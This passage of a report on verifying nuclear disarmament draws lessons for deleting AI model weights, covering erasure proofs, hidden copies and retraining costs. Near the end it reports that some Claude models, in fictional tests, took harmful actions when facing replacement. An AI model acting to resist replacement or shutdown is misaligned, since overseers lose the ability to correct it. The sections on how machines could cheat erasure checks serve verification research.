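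According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, South Africa's government listed its highly enriched uranium in its first declaration to the IAEA, in October 1991, but did not mention the weapons programme. It had no duty to explain where the uranium came from. On 17 March 1993 De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished within six days. On 24 March he told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up, and the government invited the IAEA to check.

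### Reconstructing past production

By then inspectors had been working in South Africa for more than a year. They could count the HEU in front of them, but they also needed to know whether the country had made more than it had declared. Their main tool was a material balance, which compares the uranium-235 that entered a plant with what came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + known losses + unexplained difference.

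Depleted uranium is the by-product of enrichment. It contains little uranium-235 per kilogram, but a plant produces so much of it that a tiny measurement error matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has produced 300 tonnes of depleted uranium and its staff recorded the uranium-235 content as 0.40 per cent when it was 0.38. The error amounts to 60 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than a South African weapon contained.

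The IAEA team ran into this difficulty. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies in the balances of both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations. The AEC had carefully measured its valuable enriched product but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little.

The team therefore also estimated how much HEU the pilot plant could have made. It examined many thousands of records showing when each section had run, at what settings and why it had shut down. Electricity records going back to 1980 provided a further check, because enrichment uses a lot of power. International rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. AEC staff also explained chemical losses peculiar to the plant's unusual process. By September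 1993 the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk enough that normal measurement errors could explain it.

Checking the weapons themselves was harder because they no longer existed. The team compared the logbooks ARMSCOR had kept while building them with brief handwritten lists of the parts it had removed, and matched the serial numbers on the few surviving components. ARMSCOR had no dismantling records for the demonstration device and the experimental models. Kelley, who was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that this part of the work took about 30 person-days in the field, while the uranium accounts took hundreds.

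### Why completeness is hard to prove

Inspectors who watch workers cut a missile in half need to look only at that missile. To show that a declaration is complete, they would have to rule out undeclared items everywhere else in the country. A search can reveal hidden items, but finding none does not prove that none exist, because the inspectors may have looked in the wrong places.

The IAEA worded its findings carefully. In 1992 it said that its team had found "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. In 1993 it said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared HEU matched what the pilot plant could have produced. The director general later said that this wording reflected the "impossibility" of making categorical statements in such work.

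A negative finding can mean little, as a visit to the Kalahari Desert shows. In 1992 the team asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range there. It found a metal building with a concrete floor, which its hosts described as a store and workshop. The team took samples and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing, since South Africa had never held a test at the site. But engineers had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests in the 1970s, and the team's 1992 report does not mention them.

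Inspectors could reach a fairly firm conclusion about South Africa's highly enriched uranium (HEU) because a single plant made it, and the plant's capacity limited how much it could have produced. Inspectors have no such limit when they look for hidden copies of something very easy to duplicate, such as AI model weights. Even for HEU, the method depended on old records and a government willing to hand them over. *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Pilat, 2024) recommends that disarming states declare their past production as well as their present stocks, so that inspectors can compare the two.

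South Africa hastily dismantled its weapons in secret and then destroyed most of the paperwork, which made rebuilding harder but also removed evidence that would have supported its own account. Kelley's first lesson for future cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. A front-loaded agreement can avoid the problem if inspectors record the items and copy the production history before anything is destroyed. The IAEA did something similar in 1993, when it asked South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months of further questions and then destroy it.

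The agency ended its special oversight of the old weapons sites in 2004. In 2010, 17 years after De Klerk's speech, it formally concluded that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Kelley attributes the delay largely to accounting problems, such as measuring the uranium in drums of mixed waste, and says nobody feared a revival of the weapons programme.

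### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

The inspectors regarded a weapon part as destroyed if nobody could recognise its function or measure its critical dimensions, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. They applied nearly the same standard to the two shafts at Vastrap. In July 1993, as inspectors watched, workers filled the shafts with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several depths, so that reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

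South Africa also dismantled the part of the pilot plant that had made HEU. But it still had the HEU and the people who had designed the weapons. The machine tools that had shaped the uranium and explosives were cleaned and went to commercial users. The enrichment plant for power station fuel was still running. It later closed, and the country now has no enrichment plant, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*.

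South Africa has never published the size of its HEU stock. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites an estimate of 450 to 600 kilograms of unused HEU at the end of 2002, enough for roughly seven to twelve weapons of the old design if all of it were weapons-grade. The stock is kept in a vault at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, under constant IAEA surveillance. South Africa has used some of its HEU to make medical isotopes, but its energy minister confirmed in 2024 that it still had a stockpile, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024).

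This reverses the usual pattern in arms control, in which a state destroys its stock and keeps the means of making more. It also meant that South Africa could have rebuilt a weapon sooner than the thorough destruction suggests. In the 1970s it spent the last two years before its first device waiting for HEU, a delay it would not have faced after 1993 because it had kept its HEU. While the original team was still available, South Africa could perhaps have built another crude device within a year, though no official estimate exists. A reliable weapon would have taken longer. ARMSCOR needed almost five years to go from its first deliverable prototype to a fully approved model, mostly because of strict safety and security tests. The time needed for either kind of weapon probably grew as the staff retired and the equipment was dispersed.

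### Iran: four measures and one American exit

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran had to complete the main physical steps first, and the sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done so. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and soon restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages.

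The deal therefore allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same government reversed several kinds of measure after the same exit.

| Measure | Completed | What happened later | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium shipped to Russia | December 2015 | Iran passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019 | About eight months for one bomb's worth; almost six years for a similar tonnage |
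| Core vessel of the Arak reactor removed and filled with concrete | January 2016 | Reactor still unfinished in June 2025 | Never restored |
| Surplus centrifuges stored at Natanz | January 2016 | Iran began reinstalling advanced models in September 2019 | Months |
| Centrifuges left in place at Fordow without uranium | January 2016 | Iran resumed enrichment in November 2019 | Days |

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It removed roughly two-thirds, but the deal let it store them under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. At Fordow, an underground plant, it left 1,044 installed, so to restart enrichment there, technicians had little to do except feed in uranium. Storage made cheating easier to detect, because Iran had to break a seal to take out a machine, but it added little to the time needed to restore capacity once Iran no longer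 minded being detected.

Shipping the uranium abroad gained more time. Iran still had its centrifuges, but it had to start from natural uranium to produce "one bomb's worth", which in the table means enough low-enriched uranium to yield the material for one weapon after further enrichment. If the old stock had stayed in Iran, even under seal, it would have been available on the first day.

The concrete in Iran's Arak reactor seems to have lasted best, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The reactor could have produced plutonium for bombs. Under the deal, Iran was rebuilding it to a design that would produce much less, and it continued after the United States left. In January 2019 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes to replace those it had filled with concrete. If that is true, Iran could have restored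 the old core sooner than the other parties believed. It may have chosen not to because enriched uranium offered an easier route to a weapon.

Iran's nuclear programme advanced well beyond its position before the deal. Iran had never enriched uranium above about 20 per cent before the deal, but it reached 60 per cent in April 2021, less than two years after it first broke the limits. It also learned to run more efficient centrifuges on a large scale and to make small amounts of uranium metal, the form used in a weapon's core. A return to the 2015 limits would not have removed that experience. Mayhew and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a weapons programme.

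American officials had estimated that, under the deal, Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the time at about 12 days. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium once a month, so at that speed Iran could in principle have finished between two routine checks. It would still have had to turn the material into a weapon, which most estimates said would take several months or more.

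### Iran since the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. According to Iranian officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the damage has stopped all enrichment. The ACA article also reports that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived.

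Bombing can lengthen a state's restoration time, as agreed destruction does, but in Iran it also left inspectors unable to see what remained. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the first attack began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. The agency cannot say how much remains, in what form or where. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its 20 and 60 per cent enriched uranium.

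Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors in South Africa had a single HEU plant and its records to work from. If inspectors return to Iran, they will have damaged buildings, a stock that may have been moved and a gap of well over a year in their observations.

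A US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In November the secretary of Iran's national security council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Dilution would still undo a lot of work. Uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the enrichment effort that weapons-grade material needs. If Iran diluted it to 5 per cent, each bomb's worth would need about ten to twenty times as much further enrichment, depending on how much uranium-235 Iran left in the waste. How long that took would depend on how many centrifuges Iran still had, which inspectors do not know.

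By early December 2026, nobody was known to have verified any dilution. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening it (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

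### North Korea's disabled plants and demolished tunnels

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. In 2007, in talks with the United States, China and three other countries, it agreed to disable three plants at its Yongbyon complex: a reactor that produced plutonium, a reprocessing plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and a factory that made new fuel. The chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said the aim was to make the programme difficult to restart. Disabling the plants was quicker to arrange than demolishing them, but it left the buildings and most of the heavy equipment intact.

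Work began in November 2007. The most visible step came on 27 June 2008, when North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The talks collapsed in April 2009, after the United Nations Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it would restore the plants.

North Korea restarted reprocessing much sooner than it restarted the reactor. It said on 25 April 2009 that reprocessing had resumed, less than two weeks after its announcement. The disablement had helped, because workers had already removed most of the used fuel rods, which contained the plutonium, from the reactor. North Korea did not announce the reactor's restart until April 2013, and satellite images showed signs of operation that August. Instead of rebuilding the cooling tower, engineers had connected the reactor to another system that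 used river water.

Restoring the reactor took less than four years of work, since North Korea does not appear to have worked on it throughout that period. About five months passed between the 2013 announcement and the first signs of operation. Even so, Cliff and colleagues judged in 2011 that the disablement had slowed the restoration of North Korea's capabilities.

North Korea had another way to make bomb material. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant inside the fuel factory complex it had agreed to disable. The 2007 steps targeted plutonium production, so they did not slow uranium enrichment. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that North Korea can produce both weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

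On 24 May 2018, shortly before a summit with President Trump, North Korea set off explosions in three tunnels at its Punggye-ri test site while foreign journalists watched. It invited no inspectors to examine the tunnels before or after. In early 2022 satellite images showed crews digging a new entrance to one of them, and by June the IAEA's director general reported that it had been reopened. The digging took only a few months, probably because the explosions had blocked the entrance without collapsing the whole tunnel. At Vastrap, inspectors helped plan the sealing of the shafts and watched it, and a few months' digging would not have reopened them.

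### Capability and intent

South Africa destroyed more than Iran or North Korea did, but that may not be why it stayed disarmed, because it also kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Iran had sent abroad only much less enriched uranium, and North Korea never gave up its HEU. Like other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa could have left on three months' notice, which would have ended the surveillance of its vault. For at least some years after 1993, it could probably have built a crude weapon faster than North Korea restored its reactor.

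The better explanation is that successive governments did not want the weapons. South Africa had just reached a ceasefire in Angola, the Cold War was ending, and De Klerk's government wanted to end the country's isolation. The African National Congress kept the policy of disarmament when it came to power in 1994. South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, in 1995, helped to create an African nuclear-weapon-free zone, and ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). A participant at Wilton Park's 2022 conference on irreversibility called the case perhaps the clearest proof that giving up nuclear weapons is mainly a political process.

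Intent also affects how thoroughly a state dismantles its programme. A government that has lost interest in a weapon has little reason to preserve the option of rebuilding it, while one that is bargaining will prefer steps it can reverse. South Africa's concrete plugs and North Korea's blocked tunnel entrances may therefore reflect what each government already intended more than they caused what happened next. Comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of intent from that of the physical measures. Iran gives better evidence of the measures' own effect, because its government was equally free to reverse all of them, but restarting idle centrifuges took days while replacing exported uranium took months.

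Destroying the weapons may still have mattered in South Africa because the government was about to change. Some historians suspect that De Klerk's government did not want the African National Congress to inherit nuclear weapons. The ministers who took office in 1994 inherited uranium and experienced scientists but no weapons. To become a nuclear power again, they would have had to order a new programme, pay for it, and either keep it secret or defend it in public. If the six devices had still existed, the new government could have remained a nuclear power simply by keeping them.

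## Deleting model weights and proving that no copy remains

Deleting a model's weights is the AI counterpart of cutting up a missile, but it can be undone if anyone kept a copy. Computer scientists know how to test whether a particular machine still holds the weights, but an inspector also has to check that no copy exists elsewhere. Nobody can prove that, so inspectors can only gather evidence that makes it more or less likely.

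### What a developer would have to delete

A developer that deletes only the finished model usually still has other files from which it could recover much of what it gave up.

| Item | What it is | What a state could do if it kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | Run the model at once |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved at intervals during training | Run a somewhat weaker model, or resume training |
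| Fine-tuned versions | The model after extra training for a particular use | Use most of the original's abilities |
| Distilled versions | Smaller models trained on the original's answers | Use some of the original's abilities, at lower cost |
| Data, code and training records | The material and know-how behind the model | Train a replacement sooner |

An agreement would need a definition that covers the whole family of related models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had to write such a definition because it sometimes orders companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the FTC's decision against the firm covered any work product that came "in whole or in part" from the data, including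 algorithms and equations. The FTC later ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete "any models or algorithms" it had developed even partly with its users' data.

Those words work for one company and one set of photographs, but they are too broad for a treaty on leading AI models. Developers train new models on text from the internet, and older models wrote some of that text, so "in part", read literally, could cover almost every new model. Negotiators would probably have to limit the duty to models that start from the deleted weights or that a developer deliberately trained on the deleted model's answers.

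The hardest decision is whether to delete training records. Deleting them would slow a developer that wanted to start again, but inspectors could use them to count the checkpoints and versions it made. Inspectors would want to copy or fingerprint the records before they are deleted, for the reason Kelley gave after South Africa shredded its weapons files.

### Proving that a machine is empty

Erasing a drive is easy. Under NVIDIA's instructions for its DGX B200, a server for AI work, the operator starts the machine from a separate disk image and runs a "secure erase" command on each drive. That is enough for an owner who trusts the machine, but a foreign inspector has no reason to trust it, because the owner controls the software that reports the result.

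A proof of secure erasure gets round this by using the fact that memory is finite. If a machine has to fill all its memory with data that the inspector has chosen, it has no room left for anything else. In the simplest version, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The inspector establishes how much memory the machine has.
2. The inspector sends it random data of exactly that size.
3. The machine stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
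4. The inspector picks one block of memory at random and asks for its contents, allowing only a very short time for the reply.
5. The inspector repeats the question many times and accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and on time.

The data has to be random because a machine could compress anything with a pattern in it and use the space it saved. If a cheating machine sets aside part of its memory for hidden files, it cannot answer questions about the blocks it failed to store. Ignoring lucky guesses,

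chance of escaping detection = (1 − share of memory hidden)^(number of questions).

Suppose a machine has 1,000 blocks of memory and its owner hides files in 100 of them, so that it can answer any one question with a probability of 0.9. Its chance of escaping detection is about one in 200 after 50 questions and one in 38,000 after 100. A cheat might do slightly better by mixing hidden and random data within blocks. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit on the chance of escape that accounts for any such mixing. With 256-bit blocks, the limit is about one in 24,000 for 100 questions.

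The method is much worse at finding small files. If the owner hides only one block in 1,000, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions. Fortunately for inspectors, the weights of a leading model are large:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight.

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A full rack of AI servers may have about 500 terabytes of memory and disk space, so the file would occupy 0.4 per cent of it. About 1,700 questions would reduce the chance of missing the file to roughly one in a thousand. At a thousandth of a second each, the questions would take less than two seconds, but the inspector would also need time to work out the right answers.

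The time limit stops a machine from fetching the answer from elsewhere. Earlier protocols relied on the inspector cutting the machine off from all outside help, for instance by putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary if any helper is too far away to reply in time. In a data centre, however, the next machine may be a few metres away on a very fast network. The owner could also move a hidden file from one machine to another just ahead of the inspector. Everything that can exchange data therefore has to go through the test at the same time.

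Sending 500 terabytes of random data to a rack would take two to three hours over a typical fast connection. Instead, the inspector can send a short random number, called a seed, from which the machine calculates the rest. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short, unpredictable output. Each value depends on several earlier ones, so a machine that has thrown a value away must redo a long series of calculations to recover it. The inspector chooses the series so that

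hashes needed to rebuild a missing value > hashes a cheat can compute before the time limit.

### How close the tools are to data centres

Perito and Tsudik proposed the first such protocol in 2010 to clear malicious software from cheap internet-connected devices, and most of the testing since then has been on such devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports tests of seven protocols on three small processors, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols worked, though slow devices needed several seconds. A two-terabyte file of weights is more than four million times the size of that memory.

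Engineers have begun to test ways of proving that a computer's memory has been wiped. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes trials by Amodo Design, an engineering company. The company first built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. It overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. The team then measured how fast Nvidia's H200 accelerators and a server processor could compute hashes. The processor computed 40.9 million a second, or 40,900 within the time limit of one thousandth of a second, so the team chose a series in which rebuilding a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, too many for the processor to finish in time.

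At first this looked impractically slow. The machine has to calculate about 2,000 intermediate values for every one it stores, and the team first estimated that 130 gibibytes of memory would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller parts and working on them in parallel made it far quicker. The team now estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, a much larger machine, excluding its disks.

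Disks take the longest to overwrite. A one-terabyte drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full, and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray could take more than a day. That delay matters little under a treaty that gives its members months to delete a model, but it matters much more if inspectors want to wipe working machines regularly, because the machines earn nothing during a wipe.

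The wipe always leaves some memory unerased, because the machine needs it to run the erasure program. The Amodo team hopes to get this below one gibibyte, which is far too small to hold a leading model. But the unerased memory adds up across thousands of machines, and network switches have memory too. The inspector also has to know about every drive in the building, and someone has to look inside the cabinets because a machine with an undeclared drive would pass the test.

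The test also does not rule out that a laboratory could recover data from a drive. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish their kind of erasure from permanent data destruction, which has to withstand advanced forensic techniques. The parties might prefer to shred drives that have held a leading model, since drives are cheap compared with accelerators and an inspector can watch the shredding.

By late 2026, a proof of secure erasure had worked on a very small computer, but the figures for AI servers were estimates based on measured speeds. Nobody is publicly known to have tried one on a whole data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, treats memory wiping as only one of several safeguards, along with guards, inspections and monitoring of network traffic.

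Inspecting an empty machine also doesn't show what used to be on it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors confirmed the type of each missile before workers destroyed it. An AI agreement would need a similar step, which can be done with a hash, a fingerprint of a file that reveals nothing about its contents. The developer registers a hash of each checkpoint when it is finished, and inspectors calculate the hash again before the wipe to check that it matches. Cankaya's draft includes a rule of this kind, which would require developers to register every checkpoint with at least one independent body. A match shows that the file is the one the developer registered, but inspectors would still have to run the model, or repeat part of its training, to be sure that the developer had not registered a worthless file instead of the real model.

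### Searching for copies

Even if a state perfectly wiped every declared machine, inspectors would still need to know whether undeclared copies remained. This is harder to establish for weights than for any weapon discussed so far, because copying a file, unlike enriching uranium, uses up no raw material that inspectors could account for.

Copying the weights is also quick and cheap. A data centre connection that carries 400 gigabits a second could send a two-terabyte file out of the building in 40 seconds. An ordinary pocket-sized drive could record the file in a few hours. Storing it with a commercial cloud service costs a few hundred dollars a year, while the company may have spent many millions on training.

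A search that finds nearly all the copies of a model is of very little use by itself, because a developer that deletes 999 copies and hides one can remake the rest whenever it likes. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 of its 654 SS-20s, by comparison, it would have kept only about 3 per cent of the force. The developer could restore what it had deleted as soon as it loaded the hidden file onto enough accelerators, which might take only hours.

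The developer may not know about every copy. A leading model runs in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and backup systems copy files automatically. A spy or a dishonest employee may also have taken the weights years ago. A government's declaration could therefore be incomplete even if made in good faith.

Logs are the best technical aid to proving that no copy remains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, so an unexplained two-terabyte transfer would stand out. Accelerators could also record what they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of a model they hold, and estimated in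 June 2025 that such logging was one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would store certificates of the work they had done. Under one option, a chip would lose some functions if it reported a certificate and received no acknowledgement.

A log cannot record copying that happened before it was installed. If a company trained a model in 2025 and inspectors arrived in 2027, their logs could not show whether anyone had copied the model in between. Inspectors could be much more confident that no copy remained if the model had been kept in a few monitored buildings since its first checkpoint. An agreement that may one day require deletion should therefore start by registering and monitoring new models.

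The remaining evidence comes from people. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists human inspectors and access to personnel among the means of checking an agreement. Inspectors can interview engineers separately about which versions of the model existed and where the company kept them, then compare the answers. Rewards and protection for informants would make a secret copy riskier to keep. But hiding a drive may take only two or three people, compared with hundreds for a missile regiment, so there are fewer potential informants.

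Cankaya argues that verification does not have to be perfect if cheats want to remain hidden. A government will be deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

The argument is persuasive for secret computing, because a government that runs a forbidden model month after month has to escape notice every time. But a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe gives inspectors almost nothing to detect until someone uses it. While the agreement lasts, monitoring of large data centres could make the hidden copy hard to exploit. Once the state has left and inspections have ended, it can load the weights openly. Front-loading is meant to protect the other parties after such a withdrawal, and a hidden copy defeats that protection.

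Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify even rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

### Openly released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. People and companies in many countries may have downloaded the file, and no list of them exists. A government can order websites to take the file down and can punish people for using it, but police and courts must keep enforcing these measures, and neither removes existing copies.

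Open-weight models limit what deletion can achieve. A state that deletes its best closed model can still use the best published one, whoever made it, so it loses only the difference in capability between the two. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both above the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, are open-weight models. Their weights would remain available even if every government signed the draft agreement.

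Publishing weights is therefore the only step in this field that cannot be undone, and it undermines the agreement. For deletion to matter, negotiators would first have to stop new releases of comparable models. But a ban on publishing is a continuing obligation, which a departing state could break in an afternoon. It could even publish any weights it had stolen from its rivals.

### Deletion orders and suspended models

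Companies have deleted models on government orders. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete models, and in January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes this report as evidence that the FTC's orders lead companies to destroy algorithms. The FTC has since imposed similar terms on the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, among others.

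A more recent case began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave about three million of its users' photographs to Clarifai, a company that trained facial-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid twelve years later, in March 2026. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and nine days later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes.

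These cases provide useful wording and show that deletion is a workable legal remedy, but they are weaker evidence about verification. In Everalbum and Clarifai, the public evidence of deletion is the company's own word. That may be good enough inside one country, where a company that lies to a regulator risks heavy penalties and its employees can report it. A rival government has no such power over a foreign developer, and the developer's own government might ask it to keep a copy.

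Governments can also take a model out of use without altering its weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back in service on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order took effect quickly and customers lost access, much as they would have after a deletion. But the models were only disabled, and because Anthropic still had the weights, it could restore service in less than three weeks. The length of the interruption depended on the government's decision, not on technical work. A treaty that counted withdrawn models as eliminated would credit a state for a step it can reverse in a day.

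### The case against deletion

Deleting a model destroys its useful capabilities along with its dangerous ones. Its users may lose help with writing software, translating documents and answering medical questions all at once. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop further advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Under that approach, the parties would delete only the models they judged too dangerous to keep, and most existing models would remain.

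Deleting the weights would also deprive researchers of evidence. If a model had behaved dangerously, they could no longer run it to find out why, or test whether a later model had the same fault. Inspectors might need the weights too. If one state accused another of training a model beyond the agreed limit, inspectors could test the model, unless the accused state had already deleted the weights and so removed the best evidence for or against itself.

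At least one leading developer has committed to keeping model weights rather than deleting them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full retirement process.

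Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving old models. Some users are attached to particular models, and some researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so the company thinks a credible promise of preservation may make its models safer. The reason it calls most speculative is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

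The safety argument deserves some weight in an agreement that orders the deletion of very capable models, since the developer might still be using them for its own work when the order came. But it bears more on how to delete a model than on whether to delete it. A developer could take the model out of service and disconnect the machines before it announced anything.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would probably not block a treaty. The company's constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. A government that joined an agreement could pass a law requiring deletion. A preservation policy may even help inspectors, because a company that deliberately archives its models should be able to say where the copies are.

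Rivals could also try to preserve a model for later research without leaving either side free to use it. They could encrypt the last copy and divide the key, so that nobody could open the file unless both governments agreed. A state that left the agreement would have only half the key and could not open the file, whereas it could break open sealed storage. But this would work only if the encrypted file was the last copy, and inspectors would find that as hard to establish as they would after a deletion.

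## How fast a deleted model could be retrained

Even if no copy of a deleted model survives, its developer can train another. Deletion therefore protects the other parties to an agreement only for as long as retraining takes, and it deters a state from leaving only if retraining is expensive. Algorithmic progress reduces the time and cost of retraining every year.

### What a second training run needs

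To train a model, a developer needs computing power, data, a working method and skilled staff. Much of the money for the original model went on finding out what worked. A team that remembers the results, or kept its records, can skip the failed experiments and go straight to the final run, where

cost of compute = number of operations × price per operation.

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to retrain a model, and cheaper chips reduce the cost of each operation. Data and training methods become easier to obtain when researchers publish better text collections and training recipes, or when a developer can learn from models that still exist. AI systems that write code and run experiments reduce the number of staff a developer needs.

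### The halving formula

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every h months. If the price of an operation stays the same, then

cost after t months = initial cost × 2^(−t/h).

The best-known value of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, each recording how well a language model predicted the text in one of two standard collections. They then fitted equations that separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. The compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today, a round figure for illustration, would cost

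$100 million × 2^(−24/8) = $12.5 million

in two years. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from about five to 14 months, which gives anything from $3.6 million to $30 million. Even the full $100 million is roughly what Finland plans to pay for its landmines, so the money alone would not deter a large state.

Cheaper chips shorten the halving time further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer hardware, at a 32-fold gain in ten years. If the price of an operation fell at that pace, it would halve every two years. The two rates add up (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 halvings per month), so the total cost would halve every six months, and the $100 million run would cost about $6 million after two years.

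A state that still has all its chips can use the saving to retrain the model faster instead of spending less. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. If a four-month run needed only an eighth of the operations, the same chips could finish it in about two weeks, though preparation and testing time would not shrink in proportion.

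### Newer estimates

The eight-month figure describes models trained up to 2023, and later work has produced both slower and much faster rates.

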